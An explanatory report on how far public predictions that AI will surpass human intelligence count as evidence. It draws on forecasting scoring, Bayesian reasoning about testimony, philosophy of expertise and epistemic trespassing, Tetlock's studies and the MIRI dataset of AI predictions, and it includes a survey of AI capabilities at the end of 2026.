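# Do public statements that AI will surpass human intelligence count as evidence, and how have those by researchers outside AI aged?

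## What is being claimed, and who is making the claim?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work that people do by thinking, such as translating a text, playing chess or proving a theorem. Since the field took shape in the 1950s, some well-known scholars have claimed that machines will surpass human intelligence, and others that they never will. Many made their names in psychology, economics, statistics or philosophy, and journalists still quote them on where AI is heading. How far a reader should trust such a statement depends first on what the speaker claimed, and many of these statements are too vague to check.

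### Four readings of one sentence

Suppose a professor of psychology tells an interviewer in 2026, "Machines will outperform the human mind." Many real statements are no more exact.

The professor may be making only a possibility claim, that nothing in nature rules out a machine more intelligent than humans. One working machine would prove this, but decades of failure would not disprove it, since the engineers may have used poor methods. Only an argument can count against it, such as a demonstration that brains do something no machine could copy.

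Most listeners will hear a stronger, some-day claim that somebody will build the machine, at a time the professor leaves open. The professor will have been right if the machine appears in 2040, but the claim can never be proved false, because even if the machine has not appeared by 2140, it could still appear later. The flat denial, "machines will never outperform the human mind", can be proved false on any day but never proved true. A tally of undated statements will therefore contain optimists who were right or are still waiting, and sceptics who were wrong or are still waiting, however good or bad the judgement on either side.

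If the professor adds "by the end of 2040", the claim becomes a dated prediction, which names an event and a year. On 1 January 2041 anyone can mark it true or false, as long as the professor also explained what "outperform" means. Forecasters call a question resolved once they know the outcome.

The professor might also have been thinking of a single task and meant "By the end of 2040 a machine will win a major literary prize with a novel." A task claim like this is the easiest kind to score, but also the narrowest. Chess programs, for example, overtook the best human players in the 1990s but could do nothing else. Without a year, a task claim is a some-day claim about a smaller event.

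Even a prediction that names a specific task needs a rule for deciding whether it came true. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread. He had worked on it with Claude, the company's AI model, and had written it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, considers a prize only after publication, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.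 The proof therefore fulfilled any prediction that AI would help to prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, but not a prediction that AI would help to win the Clay prize by then.

All of these are capability claims, which are about what machines will be able to do. Effect claims are about how machines will change jobs, wages or growth. A capability claim can be right even if the related effect claim is wrong, because firms may be slow to use a machine that works.

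### Who is speaking

An AI researcher designs or studies AI systems for a living. A technical forecaster, whatever their training, predicts AI progress from measured trends or an explicit model. A superforecaster has a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts across many subjects. The psychologist Philip Tetlock popularized the term after forecasting tournaments in the 2010s in which a small group of volunteers kept beating the rest. An outsider is a researcher whose standing comes from a field other than AI.

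AI researchers know the machines best, but predicting what future machines will do is a separate skill. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and warns that they may lack general forecasting skill. Superforecasters tend to have a good record of predicting elections, wars and prices, but little experience of building AI. Researchers outside AI may understand the human side of the comparison between AI and human intelligence. A psychologist can say a good deal about what the human mind does, and an economist about what happened when earlier machines took over a job.

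Some researchers are hard to classify as inside or outside AI. Herbert Simon, who made famous forecasts about machines, was a founder of AI as well as an economist and a psychologist. He won the Nobel prize in economics, did much of his research on the psychology of problem solving, and in the mid-1950s helped write the Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs. The classification also has to take account of the statement as well as the person, because the same economist speaks as a technical forecaster when extending a measured trend in AI performance and as an outsider when giving a hunch on television.

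### Scoring a forecast

Probabilities allow a more precise check of a speaker's predictions than yes-or-no answers do. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their percentages imply. For example, about seven in ten of the events they gave a 70% chance should happen.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For each question, take the probability the forecaster gave (as a number from 0 to 1), subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the difference. The score is the average over all the questions:

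Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible. (Some authors add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.)

If seven of ten questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who says 70% each time scores (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.21. One who says 50% each time scores 0.25. One who declares all ten events certain is right seven times but scores 0.30, worse than the forecaster who said 50%, because each of the three misses adds a full point before averaging. Calibration alone does not produce a very good score. A forecaster who gave 90% to the seven events that happened and 20% to the three that did not would score 0.019, because they could tell the likely events from the unlikely ones.

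The result of one forecast is little evidence of a forecaster's judgement. The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a prize from the Clay institute. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked superforecasters whether another of the seven would be solved by the end of the year. They put the chance at 10%, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. That forecast will score 0.81 if another is solved and 0.01 if not, where lower is better. But events to which a well-calibrated person gives a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, so it takes many questions to tell bad luck from bad judgement.

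The fictional professor gave no probability, so a reader who wants to score a bare "will" has to supply one. If the prediction is wrong, reading "will" as 95% gives a penalty of 0.90, while reading it as 70% gives 0.49.

### What would count as human-level AI

In this report, human-level AI means a machine that can do about everything the human mind can do. The industry usually calls this artificial general intelligence (AGI), and there is no agreement on what would qualify.

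OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests for AI, uses a different standard in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A machine could do most paid work and still fail that standard if it needed far more training than a human.

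Grace and colleagues use a stricter definition still, under which unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked about every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event. Their respondents gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap, but suspect that the wording of the questions produced at least part of it. If asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" can move the date by about seventy years, a forecast that leaves "human intelligence" undefined gives very little information about timing. It is fairest to judge each prediction by the definition its author gave, and to call it unscorable if the author gave none, because supplying a definition afterwards makes it too easy to rescue a prediction one likes.

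### What AI can and cannot do at the end of 2026

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. Before the Riemann proof, OpenAI's systems had resolved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026 and produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in September. In October the company released 706 further results, by Understanding AI's count. People still play a part. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. Claude then "far outpaced me", he said, and it supplied key steps that he does not yet fully understand. Mathematicians are also still reading a rival 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. The episode therefore shows a machine working at the level of the best human specialists in one field, but it does not show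 that people needed AI to prove the hypothesis.

AI has also closed much of the gap with people on puzzles it has not seen before. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and the goal by trial. People can solve all of them. In September GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The lower figure comes from a harness that works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other harness also let Astra reuse its hidden reasoning from earlier steps, and Astra then needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. The lower figure is the right one for comparing models, and it is still a very large jump from the 7.8% that The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness,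 not the model* gives for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

AI does less well at ordinary office work. The Remote Labor Index tests it on 240 real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork that took people 29 hours on average. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of jobs in which the AI did at least as well, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best model scored 2.5% in October 2025. By 10 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026). That is nearly double the next-best score, 21.25% for Claude Opus 5.5, which led Scale Labs' ranking before Fable 5.2 was added. The index leaves out manual work, conversations with clients and projects that run for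 months, so 41% of these jobs is a smaller share of all remote work.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested AI models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models earned 65% of the marks on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Hong and colleagues suggest that models do better on benchmarks than in an office partly because test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and companies sometimes train their models specifically for the tests.

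Physical tasks remain harder for AI. When Elon Musk declared after the Riemann proof that superintelligence had arrived, the AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that no car can yet drive itself everywhere a person can, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate* (2026) reports. Other users replied that driverless taxis already carry passengers, and that teenagers have had 17 years of practice at seeing and moving before they learn to drive. Both replies have some merit, but neither addresses LeCun's point about robots.

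With results this uneven, people can look at the same machines and disagree about whether human-level AI exists. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI in September, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. Both men could observe the technology closely and had a commercial stake in it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI based on its results on ARC Prize's own benchmark, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike the real world.

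Current AI systems do not appear to meet the published definitions, which give a firmer answer than the dispute suggests. A system that fails on more than half of a sample of freelance jobs does not yet outperform people at most valuable work, so OpenAI's own standard looks unmet. Grace and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires AI to do every task at lower cost than people, and it is further off. No system can yet do roughly everything the human mind can do. The best evidence for this is Epoch's office work, where models fell short even though the work was done on a computer, which favors them.

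That verdict may not last long. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, had access to Anthropic's internal work and estimated that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's range of uncertainty is roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the commentator Zvi.

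## When is an expert's word evidence about the future?

Few readers can judge from the technical evidence whether human-level AI is close, so most have to rely on what other people tell them, which philosophers call testimony. People also rely on testimony for train times and medical diagnoses. In those cases the railway clerk has a timetable and the doctor has seen the illness before, but nobody has seen human-level AI arrive. A professor's prediction about AI in 2040 is evidence only if the professor knows something today that bears on what will happen by then.

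### How far one statement should move a belief

Bayes' rule, a theorem about revising probabilities in the light of new evidence, turns this idea into arithmetic. It is simplest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A reader who gives human-level AI by the end of 2040 a 30% chance holds odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. On hearing a statement, the reader should multiply:

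new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a professor of psychology says that the machine will exist by 2040, and the reader thinks there was a 60% chance of the professor saying so if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. The ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5, which raises the reader's odds from 0.43 to 0.64. Probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the new probability is 0.64 ÷ 1.64 = 39%, nine percentage points higher than before.

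The same words from a different speaker can have a very different effect. Here four imaginary professors make the same prediction to a reader who starts at 30%:

| Speaker | Chance of saying it if true | Chance of saying it if false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The psychologist above | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 39% |
| An enthusiast who has said it for years | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 31% |
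| A lifelong sceptic who has had a change of mind | 10% | 2% | 5 | 68% |
| A speaker who would say it either way | 60% | 60% | 1 | 30% |

The fourth professor's statement provides no evidence, however eminent the professor and even if the prediction comes true. The same is true of a book predicting thinking machines if its author would have predicted them whatever researchers discovered, and of a critic who would call the machines a fraud whatever they did. The converted sceptic's statement changes the reader's estimate most because a conversion, though unlikely either way, is five times as likely if the machine is coming.

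Estimating these percentages even roughly requires the reader to consider what this speaker would have said if AI had been progressing more slowly. Precise figures would be misleading, because nobody can measure the percentages exactly.

### When five experts count as one

Suppose five professors independently reach the same view and make the prediction, and each statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The ratios multiply to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which raises the reader's probability from 30% to about 76%. If four of the five are just repeating the first, the probability should rise only to 39%.

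The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, showed why. If two people, X and Y, both believe a claim, their combined likelihood ratio is the product of two fractions:

(chance that X believes it if true ÷ chance that X believes it if false) × (chance that Y agrees with X if true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if false)

The first fraction is X's own ratio, and the second is what Y adds. A disciple who believes whatever the guru believes will agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so the second fraction is 1 and the disciple adds nothing. Goldman's more surprising result is that Y would still add nothing by following X only 80% of the time, or 40%, if the rate were the same whether X was right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". To count as further evidence, Y has to be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

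Many real experts probably fall between the disciple and the fully independent witness. Suppose each professor after the first, having heard the others, is 70% likely to agree if the claim is true and 60% likely if it is false. Each of their agreements then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 1.17, and after all five professors agree, the reader's probability for the claim is 54%.

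Goldman describes two ways in which a second expert can add evidence. The expert may have reached the same conclusion independently, like a second eyewitness or a laboratory that ran a different experiment. Or the expert may have listened to the first one's reasons, looked for flaws that the first had never considered, and agreed only after finding an answer to each. A psychologist who concludes from research on human reasoning that a machine could copy it brings evidence that most AI researchers don't have, but one who just read an AI company's forecast and found it persuasive adds very little. A newspaper that quotes five such psychologists is mostly repeating the company's forecast.

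Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested to Goldman that listeners who know nothing about how experts formed their views can reasonably assume the experts are independent, and so can judge a claim by how many of them accept it. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same area so often take their views from the same third person. His caution seems right for AI, where scholars in many fields read the same surveys and company announcements. A majority can also be less reliable than a minority. Goldman would not advise a layperson to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists, since he takes creationists to depend more heavily on their opinion leaders.

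### What a layperson can check

Goldman mainly asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree, without first becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people able to judge the experts (including degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Laypeople have trouble judging experts' arguments directly, because they usually cannot tell whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But they can notice when one speaker answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first speaker knows more. Quick and fluent answers are even weaker evidence, since a good debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing much.

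Credentials show that other experts found someone competent in the subject they examined, not in other subjects. A Nobel prize in economics is excellent evidence that the winner understands economics, but little evidence that the winner knows how fast AI models are improving.

Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. It found that 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions about the drug, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The researchers need not have lied, because an interest can also distort a sincere opinion. Among people who speak about AI, the heads of AI companies have the most obvious stake, and a psychologist or philosopher usually has less money at stake. Goldman adds that a whole field may share a bias, for instance if its researchers overstate their results to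 win funding. If AI researchers have such a bias, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and a reader has some reason to consult people outside the field.

The fifth kind, the track record, may be the best evidence a layperson can get. Goldman's example is the statement that an eclipse of the sun will occur over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Laypeople today can only guess whether that is true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to look up and see. If someone makes many such predictions and they keep coming true, a layperson who doesn't understand the method can still infer that the speaker has real knowledge. The same holds for a mechanic whose repairs keep working. Experts who have passed this test can then vouch for others whose own records nobody has checked.

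The scholars people quote most often about AI tend to have short track records on the subject. Many have made one or two predictions, some with no date, and a forecast for 2040 can't be scored for years.

The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that laypeople can use any of Goldman's five kinds of evidence well enough to settle a serious dispute. He accepts that these are the right kinds of evidence and that people already look for them, but argues that interpreting them correctly takes the expertise laypeople lack. For example, a trained advocate will out-argue an honest scientist who debates badly. Judging whether experts depend on each other too much is also harder than Goldman's example of the guru suggests, because good science requires a great deal of dependence. A biologist, for instance, rightly accepts much of the theory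 of evolution on trust.

Levy thinks even track records can mislead, because experts may disagree about what happened. Studies have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, but other studies find that total deaths tend to fall during recessions. If specialists cannot agree on whether a past recession increased deaths, a layperson will probably be unable to tell who predicted its effects correctly.

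Levy thinks people use Goldman's signs mainly to extend the trust they already have. Whether they trust a professor at a major university, for example, depends on whether they trust major universities. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, described his own trust similarly in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Daniel Kahneman*. He said he believed in climate change because the National Academy said it was happening. He agreed with his interviewer that its members were "my people", and added that they were not everybody's.

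Levy's objection is much weaker against a precise prediction. Anyone can find out whether a computer had beaten the world chess champion by a given year, and Levy grants that some records are easy for outsiders to read. The objection is stronger when people disagree about whether the predicted event has happened, as they do about the claims that AGI has already arrived.

### Experts outside their own field

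Linus Pauling won one Nobel prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He then announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and colds. When medical researchers ran studies and did not find the effects he claimed, he accused them of fraud and careless science. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses Pauling as a leading example of an epistemic trespasser, meaning an expert in one field who passes judgement in another without the competence to do so. ("Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge".)

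On Ballantyne's account, an expert has enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. An expert who notices that a question requires evidence or skills from another field, and who lacks them, should become less confident unless they have a good defence. Ballantyne examines three. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, but dismissing a field usually takes some knowledge of it. The second is that the expert's own evidence settles the question, which is hard to believe while well-informed people still disagree. The third, which Ballantyne expects to be among the most common, is that the expert's skills carry over to the other field.

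Psychologists have studied whether skills carry over for more than a century. In one experiment, first run in 1908 and repeated in 1941, boys fired an air gun at an underwater target. Some had first learned how water bends light, so a submerged object is not where it appears to be. When the experimenters moved the target to a new depth, these boys adjusted in fewer shots than the rest. But the new task was almost the same as the old one, and people often fail when the change is larger. Brazilian children who could do the arithmetic to sell corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper in a classroom.

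People also apply skills to problems where those skills don't work. Among ordinary mathematics problems, researchers asked a group of schoolchildren how old a ship's captain is if the ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. About three quarters answered with a number, including a boy who said 36 and explained that the question was easy because he only had to add.

A psychologist who uses knowledge of how children learn to predict how AI models will improve may be applying a principle that carries over, like the boys who understood refraction, or one that doesn't, like the boy who added the sheep to the goats. The two can feel the same to the psychologist. Ballantyne expects most experts who make judgements outside their field not to notice their mistakes, because recognizing a bad judgement about a subject takes the same knowledge as making a good one.

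An expert in a neighbouring field may still do better than someone with no training. In a study that Ballantyne describes, historians and secondary-school pupils read conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other places and periods outperformed the pupils because they knew how to weigh one account against another. Similarly, an economist who has studied how factories took up electricity may know something useful about how firms will take up AI, even without knowing how an AI model works.

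The charge of trespassing also assumes that the question belongs to a single field. Ballantyne recognizes that many questions do not, and he calls those that need evidence or skills from two or more fields "hybridized questions". Whether people have free will, for instance, used to be a matter for philosophers, but neuroscientists and psychologists now contribute evidence too.

Whether machines will match the human mind is a question of this kind, since it draws on psychology and neuroscience as well as computer science, and on economics if the prediction is about jobs. So AI researchers can trespass too, by Ballantyne's standard. A machine-learning expert who says that AI will soon do everything a nurse does is making a judgement about nursing, probably without having studied it.

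Ballantyne advises experts to learn the other field, work with someone who knows it, or answer only the part of the question that their own training covers. They can do the last of these by making a conditional statement. For example, an economist can explain what would happen to wages if machines could do all office work, and leave it to others to say when they will. In this report's terms, that is an effect claim without a capability claim, and the economist's training supports it far better than it would support a date.

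Other writers think Ballantyne is too suspicious of people who speak outside their field. The economist Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. This is a serious problem for forecasts of AI, because if AI researchers could claim the future of AI as part of their field, they would escape criticism on a subject where nobody has shown much expertise.

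The case for outsiders is also stronger when knowledge is unsettled. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* makes this kind of argument about the coronavirus: when a new virus appears, experts from other fields might have a duty to act in ways that would be irresponsible if the subject were vaccination. Predicting AI in 2040 is more like responding to a new virus, because there are no established findings that an outsider should defer to.

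Levy and Varley take a more moderate view in *Mind the guardrails*. They think outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized. But outsiders almost always lack a sense of whom to take seriously and when to be careful about dissenting, which people acquire through long experience in a field. This suggests that a philosopher who explains what the leading AI researchers believe, and why they might be mistaken, deserves more attention than one who seems unaware that they have considered the question.

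### Could anyone be an expert on this?

The argument about trespassing matters less if nobody, AI researchers included, is an expert on where AI will be in twenty years.

Kahneman spent much of his career studying the errors people make when they trust their intuition. Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied people whose intuition works well, such as experienced firefighters. They set out to find where they disagreed and found that they largely agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that judging an intuition requires asking how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Learning those regularities takes practice, with feedback that shows which judgements were wrong. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a similar consensus since the 1990s that expertise is real but emerges only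 under specifiable conditions.

Chess meets both conditions. The rules never change, and a player finds out within hours whether a plan worked. After thousands of games, as Kahneman said at the Council on Foreign Relations, only strong moves come to a master's mind. But he warned that baseless intuitions feel the same as expert ones to the person who has them. A speaker's confidence is therefore a poor guide to their knowledge.

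Years of experience are a poor guide too. Kahneman described an experiment at a large insurance company in which experienced underwriters priced the same cases. The company's executives expected two underwriters to differ by 5 to 10%. The typical difference was about 50%, and experience did not reduce it, probably because underwriters seldom learn what the right price would have been.

AI researchers meet both conditions for some of their short-term predictions, but not for long-range forecasts of human-level AI. A researcher who guesses that a change in training will improve a model's test score may know the answer within days, and can make hundreds of such guesses in a year. A career is long enough for only two or three twenty-year forecasts, and the methods in use may change completely before the first one resolves. Nobody has yet built human-level AI, on the stricter definitions, so nobody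 has had practice at recognizing when it is close.

Psychologists, economists and philosophers do not meet these conditions either, and they lack daily practice with AI systems. Superforecasters have had plenty of feedback, but mostly on questions that resolved within about a year, so it is unknown whether their skill extends to events decades away.

These conditions apply to intuition, but a long-range forecast can rest on a well-tested theory instead. Astronomers can predict the eclipse of 2130 because the laws they use have passed centuries of checks. AI has no theory that well tested. The nearest substitute is a measured trend, and a forecaster who extends one still has to judge how long it will last.

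### How experts did when someone kept score

Philip Tetlock tested how well experts forecast in a field that gives them little useful feedback. Beginning in the 1980s, he recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, most of whom had doctorates. He asked them about events such as the fall of governments, the outbreak of wars and the future of apartheid in South Africa. For a typical question, they divided 100% among three outcomes: no change, more of something, or less of it. He compared more than 80,000 of these probability estimates with what happened and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

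The average expert did little or no better than someone who gave each of the three outcomes an equal chance. Simple statistical rules, such as assuming the recent rate of change would continue, did better than the experts. The experts' claims of certainty were especially unreliable. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of their "sure things" did not.

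Tetlock also asked specialists to forecast events in parts of the world they had not studied, such as Canada for a specialist on the Soviet Union. Specialists forecasting in their own field were not noticeably more accurate than well-informed people from outside it. Some knowledge did help, since undergraduates who had read only a short briefing did clearly worse than either group. But beyond the level of an attentive newspaper reader, further study helped little.

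If specialists predict no better than educated outsiders, as Tetlock found, there is less reason to object when experts make forecasts outside their field. This gives outsiders no special authority, since they matched the specialists only because the specialists did so badly. Tetlock's questions were also about politics and economics, where the decisions of a few leaders can change the outcome. Technology may be more regular, and only scored forecasts of AI can show whether AI specialists do better than outsiders.

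How the experts thought mattered more to their accuracy than what they had studied. Using labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who explain the world through one big idea, from foxes, who draw on many and change their minds more readily. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts about their own specialty, where listeners would be most inclined to believe them.

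The experts whom the media consulted most were, on the whole, less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock did not show that fame makes anyone a worse forecaster. A simpler explanation is that producers and editors like guests who have a clear story and no doubts, and hedgehogs fit that description. An expert's fame is therefore no reason to choose a higher likelihood ratio. The statements that reach the public are also not a fair sample of what experts believe.

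## Do famous public predictions show what informed people believed?

Suppose fifty professors are famous enough for a newspaper to quote on AI. Each has a 10% chance of publicly predicting human-level AI by 2040 if the prediction is true, and a 5% chance if it is false. If a reader picks one professor in advance and that professor then makes the prediction, the likelihood ratio is 2, which should raise the reader's belief in it from 30% to 46%. But if a journalist searches all fifty for someone willing to make the prediction, and the professors speak independently, the chance of finding at least one is 99.5% if the prediction is true and 92% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.08, which should raise the reader's belief from 30% to 32%.

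The same professor can make the same statement twice and have it reach readers in different ways, which can distort their picture of what informed people believe. Statisticians call this distortion a selection effect. Researchers can measure it by comparing public predictions with survey answers from similar people, since a survey also reaches those who would otherwise have kept quiet.

### Public statements and surveys

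The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, paid for a collection of public predictions that allows a rough version of this comparison. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered 95 entries, which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala then analysed. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, later cut the collection to 65, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains. The group removed duplicates, survey averages listed as one person's view, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and statements that were not about general AI. It also dropped some entries it thought earlier researchers had collected in a biased way, and added a few they had missed.

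Where possible, AI Impacts then used each statement to work out the first year in which the speaker thought human-level AI was more likely than not to exist. For example, "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045. The median of these years was 2037.

The group compared these dates with seven surveys, matching people by field as well as it could. It separated AGI researchers from other AI researchers, and put people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists under "other".

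| Survey | Main participants | Median date in similar people's public statements | Median date in the survey | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | 11 years later |
| Kruel | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | 2 years earlier |
| AGI-09 | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | 7 years later |
| FHI | AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | within the range |
| Klein | Futurists and others | 2030–2062 | 2050 | within the range |
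| AI@50 | AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | within the range |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 | 23 years later |

AI Impacts concludes that surveys give dates roughly a decade later than public statements do. The difference averages about ten years across the four surveys with a single figure for it, but about five without the Bainbridge survey. Bainbridge's respondents are also the most similar to the outside researchers this report covers, so the gap may be widest among people from other fields. However, the collection contains very few such people, and one or two more could change the result. AI Impacts also counted the Kruel interviews as both a survey and public statements, which further weakens the comparison.

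Another flaw in the collection probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. If someone who expects human-level AI by 2030 tells an interviewer that it will exist by 2060, the collection lists 2060. The recorded date can therefore be later than the one the speaker expects, whereas survey respondents often give their expected date directly.

AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimated that the tendency to publish short-range predictions moves the median prediction earlier by less than a decade. The group expected a larger bias, about two decades, in groups that attract optimists, since people hopeful about a technology are more likely to make a career of it. A survey of the field cannot correct for this, because it reaches only people who joined. Both effects are small compared with the gap of about seventy years that Grace and colleagues found between answers to their questions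 about tasks and those about occupations.

Critics have also suspected that AI predictions follow the Maes–Garreau law, the idea that people expect an important technology to arrive shortly before their own death. If so, a 30-year-old should predict a much longer wait than a 70-year-old, and the correlation between age and predicted wait should be strongly negative. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 in the MIRI collection, which means age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in predicted waits. The collection is small, and a few very distant dates could mask a weak pattern, but it provides no reason to dismiss a prediction because the speaker is old.

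### Who got into the collection

Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, traced about 70% of the 65 predictions to just three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 came from futurists who, in the 1990s, discussed technology on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat or corresponded with people who did. The blogger Alexander Kruel obtained 23 more through interviews in 2011 and 2012. His interviewees were varied, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier, but they all answered much the same questions at about the same time.

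The searchers may have found these people because they moved in the same circles. One of the 1990s futurists had co-founded MIRI, which created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers from other communities, such as machine learning, would have found quite different predictions. He came across several that were missing from the collection.

The search found almost no predictions from some periods. It found only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on extending trends in computer power until machines matched an estimate of the brain's. They don't show what the rest of the field expected over those two decades.

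### What computer scientists expected in 1972

Some early AI researchers believed human-level machines were close, as is often said of early researchers in general. Marvin Minsky, who helped found the field, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Muehlhauser agrees that hype about AI probably peaked between 1956 and 1973, but he thinks later writers have exaggerated it, partly by quoting remarks out of context, such as Herbert Simon's about "any work that a man can do".

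A poll from 1972 gives a broader view. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. They estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. By Muehlhauser's reading, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

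Fifty years later, at the end of 2022, no such system existed, so the first two groups were too optimistic and the 42% were right. That 42% was the largest of the three groups, but histories of AI's early hype seldom mention it.

The public predictions of the time look very different. The cleaned MIRI collection has six from before 1980, and all six put human-level AI less than 30 years away. The median wait for the whole collection was 30 years. If early predictions were no more optimistic than later ones, each would have about an even chance of falling below the median, and all six would do so with a probability of 1.6% (0.5⁶).

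Selection may explain only part of the difference between the poll and the public predictions. By 1972 researchers had seen about fifteen years of slow progress, and many had probably become more cautious since the boldest statements of the late 1950s and 1960s. In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) thinks that AI researchers may have been extremely optimistic at the very beginning, but that by 1972 they held views much like those of later decades. The median answer in the poll was 50 years, while almost all later surveys gave 30 to 40.

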